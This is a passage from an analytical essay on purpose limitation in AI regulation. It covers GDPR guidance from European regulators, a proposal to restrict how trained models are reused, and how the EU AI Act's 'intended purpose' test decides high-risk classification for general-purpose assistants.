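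The EDPB says authorities should expect "a certain degree of detail" and an explanation of how the details inform the purpose. The details might include the type of model, its expected functionalities, whether the developer will use it internally or sell it to third parties, and whether it is mainly for research or commercial use. A developer may include correcting bias in its purpose, but it must identify this clearly and show that it needs personal data to do it.

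The paragraph matters because the board wants national authorities to take the "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate. But "a certain degree of detail" sets no minimum, and the explanation only "may include" the examples. The board also declined to analyse compatible use. It left authorities to decide whether and how Article 6(4) applies to AI models, so the opinion offers little help to a company that wants to train on data it collected for another purpose. The board did reject one premise of the think tank's submission to the ICO, that personal data cannot leak from a trained language model.

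### Is a list of capabilities a purpose?

The three bodies agree that a purpose such as "developing AI" is too vague. They want developers to state what kind of model they are building and what it will be able to do, though they accept a less precise purpose for training than for use. The CNIL requires both the type and the capabilities, whereas the EDPB mentions them as examples of the detail an authority may expect. The EDPB gives more attention to the commercial context, and the CNIL treats describing much of that context as good practice.

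The regulators also differ on whether training and deployment can share a purpose. The ICO treats developing a model and developing an application from it as different purposes. The CNIL allows one purpose to cover both development and use if the developer knows from the start how the model will be used, and the EDPB would decide case by case. If a single purpose covers both stages, a company that trains a model for its own product doesn't need to apply the compatibility test when it moves from training to deployment.

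A list of capabilities may not state a purpose at all. The CNIL itself defines a purpose as the aim of using personal data. A capability is something that a system can do, and people may have very different aims in using it. A model that recognises voices could help a bank check who is calling, or help an employer find out which member of staff spoke to a journalist. The wording that the CNIL accepts covers both uses, though someone whose voice is in the training data might well care which one the model is put to.

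Regulators can answer that the developer's aim during training is to make the tool. This aim is genuine, and it limits how the data may be used. The Article 29 Working Party's test was whether an outsider could tell which uses of the data a purpose covers. If the stated purpose is to train a language model with certain functions, the developer may not look up individuals in the dataset or sell the dataset to an advertiser. Listing those functions also partly answers Funta and Kohlenz's objection to "machine learning" as a purpose, since the list describes the product and not just the technique.

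This answer is convincing for the training data but less so for the finished model, which keeps all its capabilities whoever uses it. A list that fits almost every language model may also exclude nothing in practice. To fully describe what the developer is doing, the list needs a reason, such as selling access to businesses or carrying out public research. The EDPB's contextual details include one. A statement of the type, capabilities and reason comes closer to an ordinary purpose than the CNIL's minimum does.

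### Guidance since 2024

The most recent EU text on the subject is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July. On purpose limitation, the board only repeats the rule and refers readers to its 2024 opinion. The new material is in its discussion of legitimate interests, where it says that a developer that hasn't yet decided how a general-purpose model will be used should refer to the objective behind the model's development, indicating for example whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the 2024 opinion did not address this.

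The EDPB distinguishes a purpose from an interest, which is the broader benefit a controller hopes to gain from the processing. For example, training a chatbot's model is a purpose, while making money from the chatbot is an interest. Because of this distinction, the advice doesn't settle how to word a purpose. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

In March 2026, Britain's ICO revised its general guidance to reflect the new Data (Use and Access) Act. The updated text, *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, lists reuses that UK law now treats as compatible, such as detecting crime, responding to emergencies and collecting taxes. AI training is not on the list, and the guidance contains nothing specific to AI. In July, the ICO's *Technology* page showed that its guidance on foundation models (general-purpose models) was still being drafted, with publication due that summer.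 The compliance company NAVEX reports that the ICO has given the same stage-by-stage advice for AI agents.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this work. The report's observations on AI have separate headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for purpose limitation. The regulator may be dealing with purposes mainly through those other duties.

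### One language model at four stages

Suppose a French company scrapes web pages, trains a language model on them and sells access to it. A housing association buys access, adapts the model to draft replies to tenants who request repairs, and then deploys it. The illustrative wordings below combine the CNIL's requirements with the EDPB's advice. No authority has approved them.

| Stage and controller | Draft purpose |
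|---|---|
| Scraping: the developer | To build a dataset of public web pages in French and English for training the language model described in the next row. The dataset leaves out pages behind a login, sites that block scraping and sites used mainly by children. |
| Training: the developer | To train a large language model that can answer questions, summarise and correct text, translate between French and English, and draft letters and reports. The model cannot process images or sound. The developer will sell access to businesses, some of which might use it to screen job applicants. |
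| Building the application: the housing association | To adapt the model to draft replies to repair requests, using the past two years' requests and replies with names, addresses and phone numbers removed. |
| Using the application: the housing association | To draft a reply to each repair request, which a member of staff checks before sending. The association does not use the messages to assess tenants and does not pass them on for training. |

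The exclusions in the scraping purpose follow the EDPB's draft guidelines, under which a developer should set its collection criteria before it starts collecting. Strictly speaking, the exclusions are safeguards, but they help outsiders see what the purpose covers. A developer that pays a contractor to scrape to its detailed instructions will generally still be the controller. If the developer buys a ready-made dataset, it and the seller are in principle each responsible for their own processing. The CNIL would expect the developer to check that the dataset isn't manifestly unlawful, for instance because it came from a leak.

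The developer also has to make its purpose known to people it has never dealt with. Under the EDPB's draft, it may do this through a notice on its website if contacting everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. But a company that fine-tunes a model on recent messages from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, would have to inform each of them.

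The training purpose follows the CNIL's pattern. Its sentence about images and sound describes a function excluded by design. A contractual ban on screening job applicants would instead belong with the conditions of use, because the model could still screen them. The training purpose is the vaguest of the four, and a blogger whose posts are in the dataset could not foresee the housing association's use of the model from it. It should satisfy an authority that follows the CNIL's sheet, but the ICO might still ask why training a model to translate and summarise requires the personal details in the blogger's posts.

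By the third stage, the model's intended use is known. The CNIL treats fine-tuning as part of development, so the housing association has the same duties for its adapted model as any other developer. Because it collected the old requests in order to arrange repairs, it has to apply the compatibility test, which it could probably pass for much the same reasons as the broadband company with its support assistant. The association can also easily tell which data it doesn't need. For example, tenants' rent records won't help the model answer a message about a leaking roof.

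The running application handles messages from people writing in now, most of whom were probably not in the training data. The last purpose is narrow enough for a tenant or an authority to notice a breach. If a manager searches the messages for tenants who complain often, the association is using the messages for another purpose. If the developer wants to keep the messages to train its next model, it needs its own purpose and legal ground, and the association must justify passing them on.

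Several technology companies recently planned something similar on a much larger scale. They intended to train models on data from private messages that users had let AI agents and similar tools access, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). The Irish authority told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to go ahead. It objected to the intrusion on users and on the people who write to them, who probably don't know that an agent is involved. It did not mention purpose limitation, so a more precise statement of purpose would probably not have made the plans acceptable.

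## The proposal to bind trained models to a purpose

Stating a purpose for each stage of a model's life limits only the stages that involve personal data, so it would not stop the hospital in the voice example from selling a model from which no patient can be identified. Lawyers dispute how many models are free of personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think models need their own rule, because the harm from reusing a model doesn't depend on whether anyone can be identified from its weights. They posted their proposal as a preprint in January 2024, and a law journal published it in 2025.

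### What the two definitions would block

An insurer that wants to screen callers could either buy the hospital's model or obtain the anonymised dataset and train its own, so Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote a definition for each route.

Purpose limitation for models restricts the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected. If patients gave a hospital voice recordings to improve diagnosis and treatment, the hospital could give a model trained on them to another clinic for diagnosis but could not sell it for insurance scoring. The same limit would apply to the clinic.

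Under purpose limitation for training datasets, anyone who wants to train a model on a dataset must prove why the data were originally collected, and the model's training and use must follow that purpose. This applies even if the data are anonymous.

| Step | The GDPR, if data and model are anonymous | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital gives the model to a clinic for diagnosis | Does not apply | Allowed |
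| The hospital sells the model to the insurer for scoring callers | Does not apply | Forbidden by the definition for models |
| The insurer builds the model into a larger risk model | Applies once the insurer processes a caller's data | Forbidden by the definition for models |
| The hospital gives the anonymised dataset to the insurer | Does not apply | Not expressly forbidden |
| The insurer trains its own scoring model on the dataset | Does not apply | Forbidden by the definition for datasets |

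The ban on building the model into a larger one matters because such reuse is easy to hide. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, a German version of their argument, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) describe a model that predicts a person's risk of hepatitis B from social media data. A company could build it into a recruitment system whose only output is whether to invite someone to an interview. The system might never display or store a hepatitis score, and a rejected applicant could hardly prove that such a model had influenced the decision.

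The dataset definition restricts training but not the handover itself. Ruschemeier gives a possible reason in heise online's interview *AI models*. In a liberal society, the state has to justify each restriction by pointing to a risk, and one can't infer harm from anonymised data in general. The risk is easier to show once somebody trains a model on the data to make predictions about people.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a British health research database, as a real case of the second route because it had shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers. Their definition might not have stopped the sharing. An insurer that wanted to train a model on the data would have had to prove why the volunteers' data had been collected and show that its model served that purpose. The outcome would have depended on what purposes UK Biobank had described to the volunteers, and on whether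 the insurer trained a model or only calculated averages.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not always word the dataset rule so strictly. On their project page, they require only that the model's purpose be "compatible" with the original one, and parts of the preprint use the same word. This might let a crisis helpline use the voice model to notice distressed callers, which is close to research and treatment but is neither. But they criticise the GDPR's own compatibility factors as rather insubstantial and arbitrary, and object that controllers apply the factors themselves. So a compatibility test for models would need firmer criteria than the GDPR's.

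### Trust, power and predicted information

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that using the results to price insurance betrays the trust of patients who gave their recordings to improve psychiatry, even if nobody ever learns who those patients are. If this happens often, fewer people may volunteer for studies. They apply the same reasoning to data that people never chose to give, such as the records that German public health insurers must supply for research. In return for the GDPR's lenient treatment of research, they want models and anonymised datasets that come out of research to stay within research.

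The second argument is that the owner of the voice model has power even before using it on anybody, because the owner can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice they can record. Under the proposal, the law would control this ability itself. If the law applied only once someone used the model, each caller would have to object alone, and a single violation is hard to prove, often does little damage and rarely reaches a court.

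The third argument is about the privacy of people whose data was not used to train the model. A social media platform could train a model on the anonymised data of 1,000 users to predict who drinks heavily, so that it can show them information about addiction. It could then apply the model to another user, who never consented. Anonymisation protects only the users in the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier use this example to show that the people whose data trained a model are usually not the people it is applied to. They call the interest at stake "predictive privacy", which someone can violate by estimating a fact about a person even if nobody leaked it.

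The trust argument fits the two definitions well, because it explains why the original purpose should count. The arguments about power and privacy fit less well, because the source of training data is at best a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. A company could pay 10,000 people to record their voices for insurance scoring. It would gain the same power over callers as the insurer in the example, and the callers would lose the same privacy, even though the model would serve the purpose the company collected the data for. The definitions could also block harmless uses, such as using the voice model to improve dictation software for people with depression.

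The German article partly addresses this by requiring that a model's purpose be legitimate as well as stated in advance. An institution with democratic legitimacy would decide which purposes are desirable, and it could reject the company's scoring model even if the company had recruited its speakers honestly. This part of the proposal protects callers without relying on the history of the data.

### A collective decision in place of consent

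Under the GDPR, purpose limitation gives individuals some control over information about themselves, and a patient can consent to a new purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are mainly concerned with harm to others, including effects on groups and on society as a whole. In the published version of their article, they count lost trust in research, the power of model owners and predicted information together as collective harm.

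Consent protects poorly against this kind of harm. A patient who consents to an insurer training a model on her voice makes it easier to assess thousands of strangers, and she cannot consent for them. Ruschemeier told heise online that people are unaware that they are "not deciding for themselves, but for the entire community". A right to object works no better, because the model depends on the whole dataset and one patient's withdrawal would barely affect it.

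Under the proposal, a public body would therefore decide whether to restrict a model's reuse. The proposal draws on environmental law, which restricts dangerous activities before anyone is hurt, and on the principle of proportionality, which weighs a restriction against what it achieves. The case for a restriction grows stronger, and the decision needs more democratic legitimacy, when a reuse could affect more people and more important legal interests. The owner's position also matters, because a large company with extensive data can do more with a model than a small clinic can.

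Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that the social benefits of AI are still speculative in most fields, while the harms are proven. A regulator couldn't assume this. If the voice model were shown to help doctors detect depression earlier, a proportionality test would have to count that benefit, including for patients whom a rule might prevent from using the model. The claim matters most for broad restrictions, since a narrow ban on insurance scoring is easy to justify even if AI is very useful elsewhere.

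### Tracing, assessment, registration and hosted access

Enforcement would start before training. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require anyone who trains or reuses a model to check that the model's purpose matches the purpose of the data, a duty they call "backward accountability". If the data came from someone else, the developer would have to find out why the data were first collected, even if they have since been anonymised. In practice, a record of that purpose would have to accompany every dataset from owner to owner.

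The developer would also assess what others could do with the finished model, including uses it doesn't intend. The hospital would have to write down that insurers and employers could use its voice model to screen people. According to the proposal, ethics committees and funding bodies often overlook such uses when a project has a good primary purpose, and a secondary use may come years later, perhaps after another company has bought the developer.

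If the assessment finds a high-risk secondary use, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. Under the proposal, registration would probably apply to very large models, powerful open-source models and any model that permits a use on the AI Act's high-risk list. A model could also need registration because it reaches many people, for instance through office software. The developer of the voice model would have to register it because employers could use it to screen applicants.

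The developer of a registered model would need the authority's permission to publish the weights. If the authority agreed, the developer would publish the risk assessment along with the model. Otherwise, the authority could require hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's computers and outsiders send it inputs and receive its answers through an interface. The hospital could then give a clinic access, refuse an insurer and still let independent researchers test the model.

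Researchers with hosted access can only send inputs, so they learn less than those who can inspect the weights, and a hospital team whose grant has ended may not want to host the model for years. The design also depends on developers being honest at the start, because their own assessment determines whether they must register. A developer that doesn't mention insurance scoring might never have to register, even though the authors object to self-declared purposes in the AI Act. An authority could reduce this problem by checking some unregistered models itself.

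Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would place the scheme within the AI Act's institutions. The EU database of high-risk systems could also record the purposes of models, and the European Commission's AI Office could check that later uses are compatible with them. Their German article also proposes an EU supervisory body to write guidance on identifying purposes. In a talk at Oxford in June 2025, they presented criteria for putting the scheme into practice through a tiered system to register, monitor and, where necessary, restrict the purposes of models.

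Contracts could achieve part of this without new legislation. The Montreal Data License, set out in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019), offers data owners a research option. A researcher who accepts it may use a model trained on the data, and the model's output, only for research, and may not make the model available to third parties. Mühlhoff wants licences with purpose limits for open data too. But a licence binds only those who accept it. If a researcher broke the terms and passed the voice model to an insurer, the hospital might have a claim against the researcher but none against the insurer, whereas a statutory limit would bind both.

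### Objections from the debate on big data

In the German article, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer two writers who discussed big data and the GDPR's purpose limitation before the proposal for models appeared. The first, Hildebrandt, argued that large datasets are valuable because they reveal patterns nobody predicted. If so, it is presumptuous to demand a purpose before anyone has looked at the data.

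The proposal is meant to leave room for exploration. "Basic research" would be a valid purpose for training a model, and its developers would need a new review only when they wanted to put it to practical use. This is sensible for a university laboratory but harder to reconcile with the two definitions, which both restrict training itself. If any developer could train under the label of basic research, the original purpose of the data would hardly limit training, and nearly all the protection would come from the later review.

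The second writer, Hahn, uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a use of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Hahn suggests that the theory could support stricter enforcement of purpose limitation against companies with great power over data. The authors answer that the theory protects the people in the training data, whereas an anonymous model no longer contains information about them. That answer seems to overlook that the theory could also protect the caller. Someone who calls an insurer's hotline shares her voice to ask about a policy, and the norms of that conversation do not include a psychiatric assessment.

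### A model trained on web text

The hospital collected its recordings from a known group of people for one stated purpose. A developer of a general-purpose language model might scrape a recipe blog, obituaries, a town council's minutes and a forum where tenants discuss repairs, along with millions of other pages. The definition for models allows only the purposes for which the training data was collected, and for web text that phrase can mean at least three things.

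On the strictest reading, a use of the model must fit the purpose of every source in its training data. No use serves both a blogger's wish to share recipes and a family's wish to announce a death, so the rule forbids the model altogether. On a lenient reading, a use need only fit the purpose of one source. This would allow almost any use, because the web includes pages written to sell insurance, recruit staff or win elections.

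Under the third reading, only the developer's own scraping counts. The developer collected the pages to train a general-purpose model and then trained one. The rule then permits whatever purpose the developer declared, and the proposal adds little to the stage-by-stage approach of the CNIL and the ICO. The dataset definition counts against this reading because it refers to the original purpose of the collection. But the blogger wrote the recipes rather than collecting them, so the developer was the first to collect them.

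Relaxing the rule to require only a compatible purpose doesn't solve the problem. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, considers it "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure compatibility with the original purposes once a developer offers a model to many third parties through an interface. The article mentions three of OpenAI's specialised versions of ChatGPT, one that gives laundry advice, one that suggests recipes and one that helps users negotiate. The recipe assistant might be compatible with the purpose of the recipe blog. The other two are much further from that purpose, although all three could run on the same weights.

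The German article proposes applying purpose limitation to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable and far-reaching ones, and accepts that this rules out models with open-ended purposes. Taken literally, the proposal would ban the leading general-purpose models in their present form. As an alternative, the article suggests drawing up a list of permitted purposes, actors and settings for these models through democratic processes. It leaves the detailed list to separate work.

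Such a list would change the definition considerably, because any use on the list would be lawful, whatever the blogger or the bereaved family had intended. The trust argument would then give the rule little support, and the case for it would rest on the power of model owners and the harm to third parties.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier compare this to the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records. It permits reuse for purposes such as monitoring public health, producing statistics and testing algorithms for medical care. It prohibits reuse to exclude people from insurance, change their premiums or advertise to them. Ruschemeier told heise online that the permitted purposes are very broad and it is unclear how anyone can control anonymised data after a permitted user passes it on.

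Such a list is easier to write for health records than for a language model. People ask the same model to explain a tax form, find a spreadsheet error and write a wedding speech. Broad entries such as "education" or "administration" would exclude very little, while narrow entries would outlaw harmless uses that nobody had thought to include, and each new use would have to wait for a decision. Legislators could avoid this by listing only prohibited purposes, such as using any model to infer an insurance applicant's mental illness. That would directly protect the caller in the voice example, but it would ban a particular use without requiring anyone to state a purpose in advance.

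The original definitions may still have a smaller use in regulating general-purpose AI. Suppose the developer wants to add the hospital's recordings to its web text so that the model understands speech better. Under the dataset definition, the developer would have to show that the model's training and use serve psychiatric research. It could not do so, and would have to leave the recordings out. Legislators could apply the rule to data that hospitals, schools and employers collect from known groups of people for a stated purpose, and regulate models trained on the open web in some other way.

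## The AI Act's approach: the provider's intended purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for a product depend mainly on what its provider says the product is for. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A provider has strict duties if it offers a tool for ranking job applicants, but hardly any if it offers a spelling checker built on the same model. These duties don't depend on where the training data came from, so regulators can apply the law to a model trained on millions of web pages without establishing why those pages were written.

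### A method from product safety law

A kitchen thermometer and a fever thermometer may contain the same sensor, but only the fever thermometer is a medical device under EU law, because its manufacturer sells it for detecting illness. If a parent uses the kitchen thermometer to check a child for fever, its manufacturer doesn't become a maker of medical devices. Safety law needs some rule like this because people can use almost any object dangerously, and no manufacturer can test for every dangerous use. Testers can also use the stated purpose to decide what to measure, such as the fever thermometer's accuracy between 35 and 42 degrees.

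EU legislators applied the same method to software. Article 3(12) of the AI Act, as reprinted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider that advertises a system for grading exams can't later rely on a private memo that gives it a different purpose.

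Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems. For example, a landlord might use software sold for scoring loan applicants to score would-be tenants. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risk of such misuse and warn about it in the instructions. But foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk, and a provider whose product is not high-risk has no general duty under the Act to consider misuse, even if it is easy to predict.

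### How the purpose decides the classification

A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting and credit-scoring software as examples.

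Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The European Commission calls the intended purpose the "only relevant determinant". The provider has to decide whether the system is high-risk before putting it on the market. Software that scores companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the provider also intends it for judging individuals' personal finances.

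Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. An employer who reads every application after the software has ranked them is still using a high-risk system, because the reading doesn't change the purpose of the ranking. The provider also can't avoid the classification by splitting the ranking among several modules or cooperating AI agents, because the draft guidelines assess such a combination as one system.

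Article 6(3) exempts minor tasks within a listed use. A provider can claim the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does only preparatory work for an assessment. Software that finds duplicate job applications would probably qualify. Systems that profile people never qualify, which rules out most tools that score or rank individuals.

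The hospital's voice model could be subject to three sets of duties. If a company sells it to psychiatrists as a diagnostic aid, it is probably high-risk as a medical device. A version that health insurers use to set premiums is high-risk under Annex III. The same weights would probably not be high-risk in dictation software that handles slow speech better.

The declared purpose is not always decisive. Under Article 6(1), a "safety component" includes a part whose intended purpose is to prevent danger, such as a system that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. It also includes a part whose failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended it for.

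### Duties for products and limits on data

The AI Act allows an insurer to use the voice model to price policies if the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems and no other law prohibits the use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would forbid it.

| | Purpose limitation (GDPR) | Intended purpose (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who states the purpose | The controller, for its own processing | The provider, for its customers' use |
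| What the purpose is attached to | Personal data | An AI system, with or without personal data |
| When | No later than collection | Before the system goes on the market |
| What follows from it | A limit on later uses of the data | A set of duties |
| Someone wants a new use | It must be compatible, or rest on consent or legislation | It is lawful unless the Act or another law bans it, but it may bring new duties |

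The Act binds some users to the provider's purpose. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system under their own authority, called deployers, must follow its instructions for use. A company using an ordinary writing assistant has no such duty. Article 5 also bans a few practices, including social scoring, because of their effects on people, whether or not they depart from a declared purpose.

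The GDPR and the AI Act both apply when a system handles personal data. They overlap in Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider, as part of its data governance, why any personal data was originally collected. The Act does not require the system's own purpose to match that original purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would add that requirement.

### When someone changes the purpose

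A supermarket chain pays for a writing assistant that is not high-risk. Its personnel department then uses it to score job applicants. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The chain now has to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system meets the requirements, for software it didn't build and can't inspect.

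The company that made the assistant stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate. Under the current wording of Article 25(2), shown in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it must supply enough documentation for others in the chain to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added this list and made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine.

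However, the original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The chain would still have all the duties of a provider, but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. It would probably have to give up the plan or find another supplier. So an exclusion in the provider's documents doesn't forbid the new use, but can make it very hard to carry out lawfully.

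A business that builds a recruitment product on another company's model is in a better position. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the business needs, and the exception for excluded uses doesn't apply to that paragraph. But a model developer that doesn't want to be involved in recruitment can still decline the contract.

Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the insurer bought the hospital's diagnostic aid and turned it into a pricing tool, the provision on substantial modification would apply instead, because substantial modification includes changing the purpose for which the original provider had the system assessed. The insurer would still become the provider.

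It is less clear how much a user has to do before the purpose changes. A manager who pastes one CV into a chatbot and asks for an opinion has used it for recruitment, but it would be odd to expect a conformity assessment from her. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists them among several guidelines meant to make the high-risk rules workable for systems that change often. Whether retraining makes a company the provider of a new *model* is a separate question with its own thresholds.

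### Why general-purpose models got their own rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. Intended purpose is a poor criterion for a model whose developer has no particular use in mind, and the companies that build products on the model depend on the developer for information.

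Articles 51 to 55 therefore start from what a model can do. The Commission uses training computation as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose, because a developer can measure it and it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the product. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a working paper suggested a threshold of 10²² arithmetic operations, but the Commission's final guidelines settled on 10²³, combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

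Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models get some relief from these duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

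These rules still cover purpose, since the documentation must include the tasks that the model is intended to perform, the kinds of systems that others can build it into, and the provider's acceptable use policy. But the list of tasks doesn't have to be short, and it doesn't change the provider's duties. "Answering questions, writing and translating text" would presumably be enough, although it excludes very little, like the lists of capabilities that the CNIL accepts.

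The chapter on models has applied since August 2025, and according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The chapter covers the model underneath a chatbot, but the chatbot itself is an AI system, so Article 6 applies to it. Someone therefore has to work out the intended purpose of a product that its provider sells for nearly every use.

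### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers providers that market a system for almost any setting or task without setting consistent limits or ruling out high-risk uses. The system's intended purpose is then "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", which makes the system high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

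Failing to mention a use therefore counts against a provider. The Commission seems to reason that a company selling a tool for every task has already included recruitment, even if it never mentions recruitment. On an ordinary reading of Article 3(12), that company doesn't intend its product for recruitment. But the Commission's inference is fair, because Article 3(12) makes advertising part of the evidence of intended purpose.

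The reference to foreseeable uses is harder to justify. Two paragraphs earlier, the draft places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose by definition, yet here it treats foreseeability as a sign that a use falls inside it. The passages are consistent only if whether a foreseeable use counts as intended depends entirely on whether the provider has properly excluded it. A customer who ranks applicants with the system would then be misusing it if the provider had excluded that use, and using it as intended otherwise.

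If the Commission keeps this wording, an unrestricted chatbot will be high-risk in several areas at once. Its provider would have to show that it is fit for ranking applicants, marking exams and assessing asylum claims, among other uses. Few companies would attempt that for a single product. They would more likely exclude the listed uses, or sell separate products for recruitment and for schools. For general-purpose products, this would be the AI Act's closest equivalent to the GDPR's duty to specify a purpose.

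In *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, Smith (2026) observes that the passage contradicts assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants. His title states the default correctly, but a provider can override it by setting consistent limits.

### Does the user fix the purpose?

The law firm DLA Piper starts from a different reading in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). It reasons that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decides what to do with it and so defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense. If the use is high-risk, the user may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The firm thinks the Commission's draft largely confirms this, but that paragraph 12 in effect adds a presumption against broadly marketed products, which providers may struggle to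 rebut.

The two readings differ on who has to show that the assistant is safe for scoring applicants. If the user fixes the purpose, the supermarket chain has to. If the assistant was high-risk from the start, its developer has to, and the chain has only a deployer's lighter duties. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it once for thousands of customers. The chain knows its own vacancies and applicants, but a small firm in its place might have nobody who could carry out an assessment.

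The wording of Article 3(12) favours the Commission, because it refers to the use that the *provider* intends, and customers do not control the provider's sales material. Article 25(1)(c) gives DLA Piper some support, because it names general-purpose systems and implies that some of them are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose. But the provision would still have a function under paragraph 12, since it would apply to chatbots whose providers had properly excluded high-risk uses. The Commission therefore has the stronger textual argument, though it stretches the word "intended" when it relies on silence alone.

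Neither reading is settled. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and accepted comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by a compliance company, the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had not done so by early December, so paragraph 12 is still a draft and could change.

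### Usage policies as statements of purpose

AI companies publish usage policies to tell customers what they may not do with a product. These policies are mainly contract terms, and companies typically write them to address abuse such as fraud or harassment. Under paragraph 12, they are also evidence of what the product is for.

A policy made up of prohibitions is awkward evidence of a product's intended purpose, because everything the AI company forgot to prohibit remains intended. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a controller has to say what it will do with the data, and whatever it leaves out is not covered. The AI company can also change its policy quickly. If it drops an exclusion for recruitment to win customers in that field, it changes the product's intended purpose and should reclassify the product.

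The table below uses an invented office assistant, comparable to the leading chatbots, to show how much depends on the provider's wording. The provider advertises the assistant as help with any task at work. Each row applies paragraph 12 to ranking job applicants, unless it names another use. No authority has ruled on such a case.

| What the provider's materials contain | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
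| The usage policy forbids fraud and harassment and doesn't mention recruitment | Yes | The product is for everything, and nothing excludes the use |
| The policy forbids decisions about applicants without human review | Probably | Ranking with review is still permitted, and review doesn't change the purpose |
| The policy forbids ranking applicants, but a sales page shows a personnel manager making a shortlist with the assistant | Yes | The advertising promotes what the policy excludes |
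| The policy, instructions and sales pages all exclude ranking applicants, and nothing mentions marking exams | Yes, because of the exams | The exclusion covers only one listed use |
| All the materials exclude every use in Annex III, and the examples show letters, spreadsheets and meeting notes | Probably not | The limits are concrete and consistent |

The case in the second row is likely to surprise careful companies. A rule that a person must check each decision implies that customers may carry out the high-risk use, because it regulates how they do so. The rule may well prevent harm, but the provider would have to forbid the use itself to stay out of the high-risk category.

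The third row describes a common risk. DLA Piper notes that many providers of general-purpose AI refer in their marketing to personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch areas in Annex III. A provider could still sell to personnel departments, for example by showing the assistant booking interview rooms on its sales page. As DLA Piper reads the draft, tools that only structure CV data, find duplicates or plan interviews can fall outside the high-risk rules as long as they don't affect the substance of a decision.

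Even in the last row, the assistant can still rank applicants, because the exclusion changes the provider's legal position but not the software.

### The dates set by the AI Omnibus

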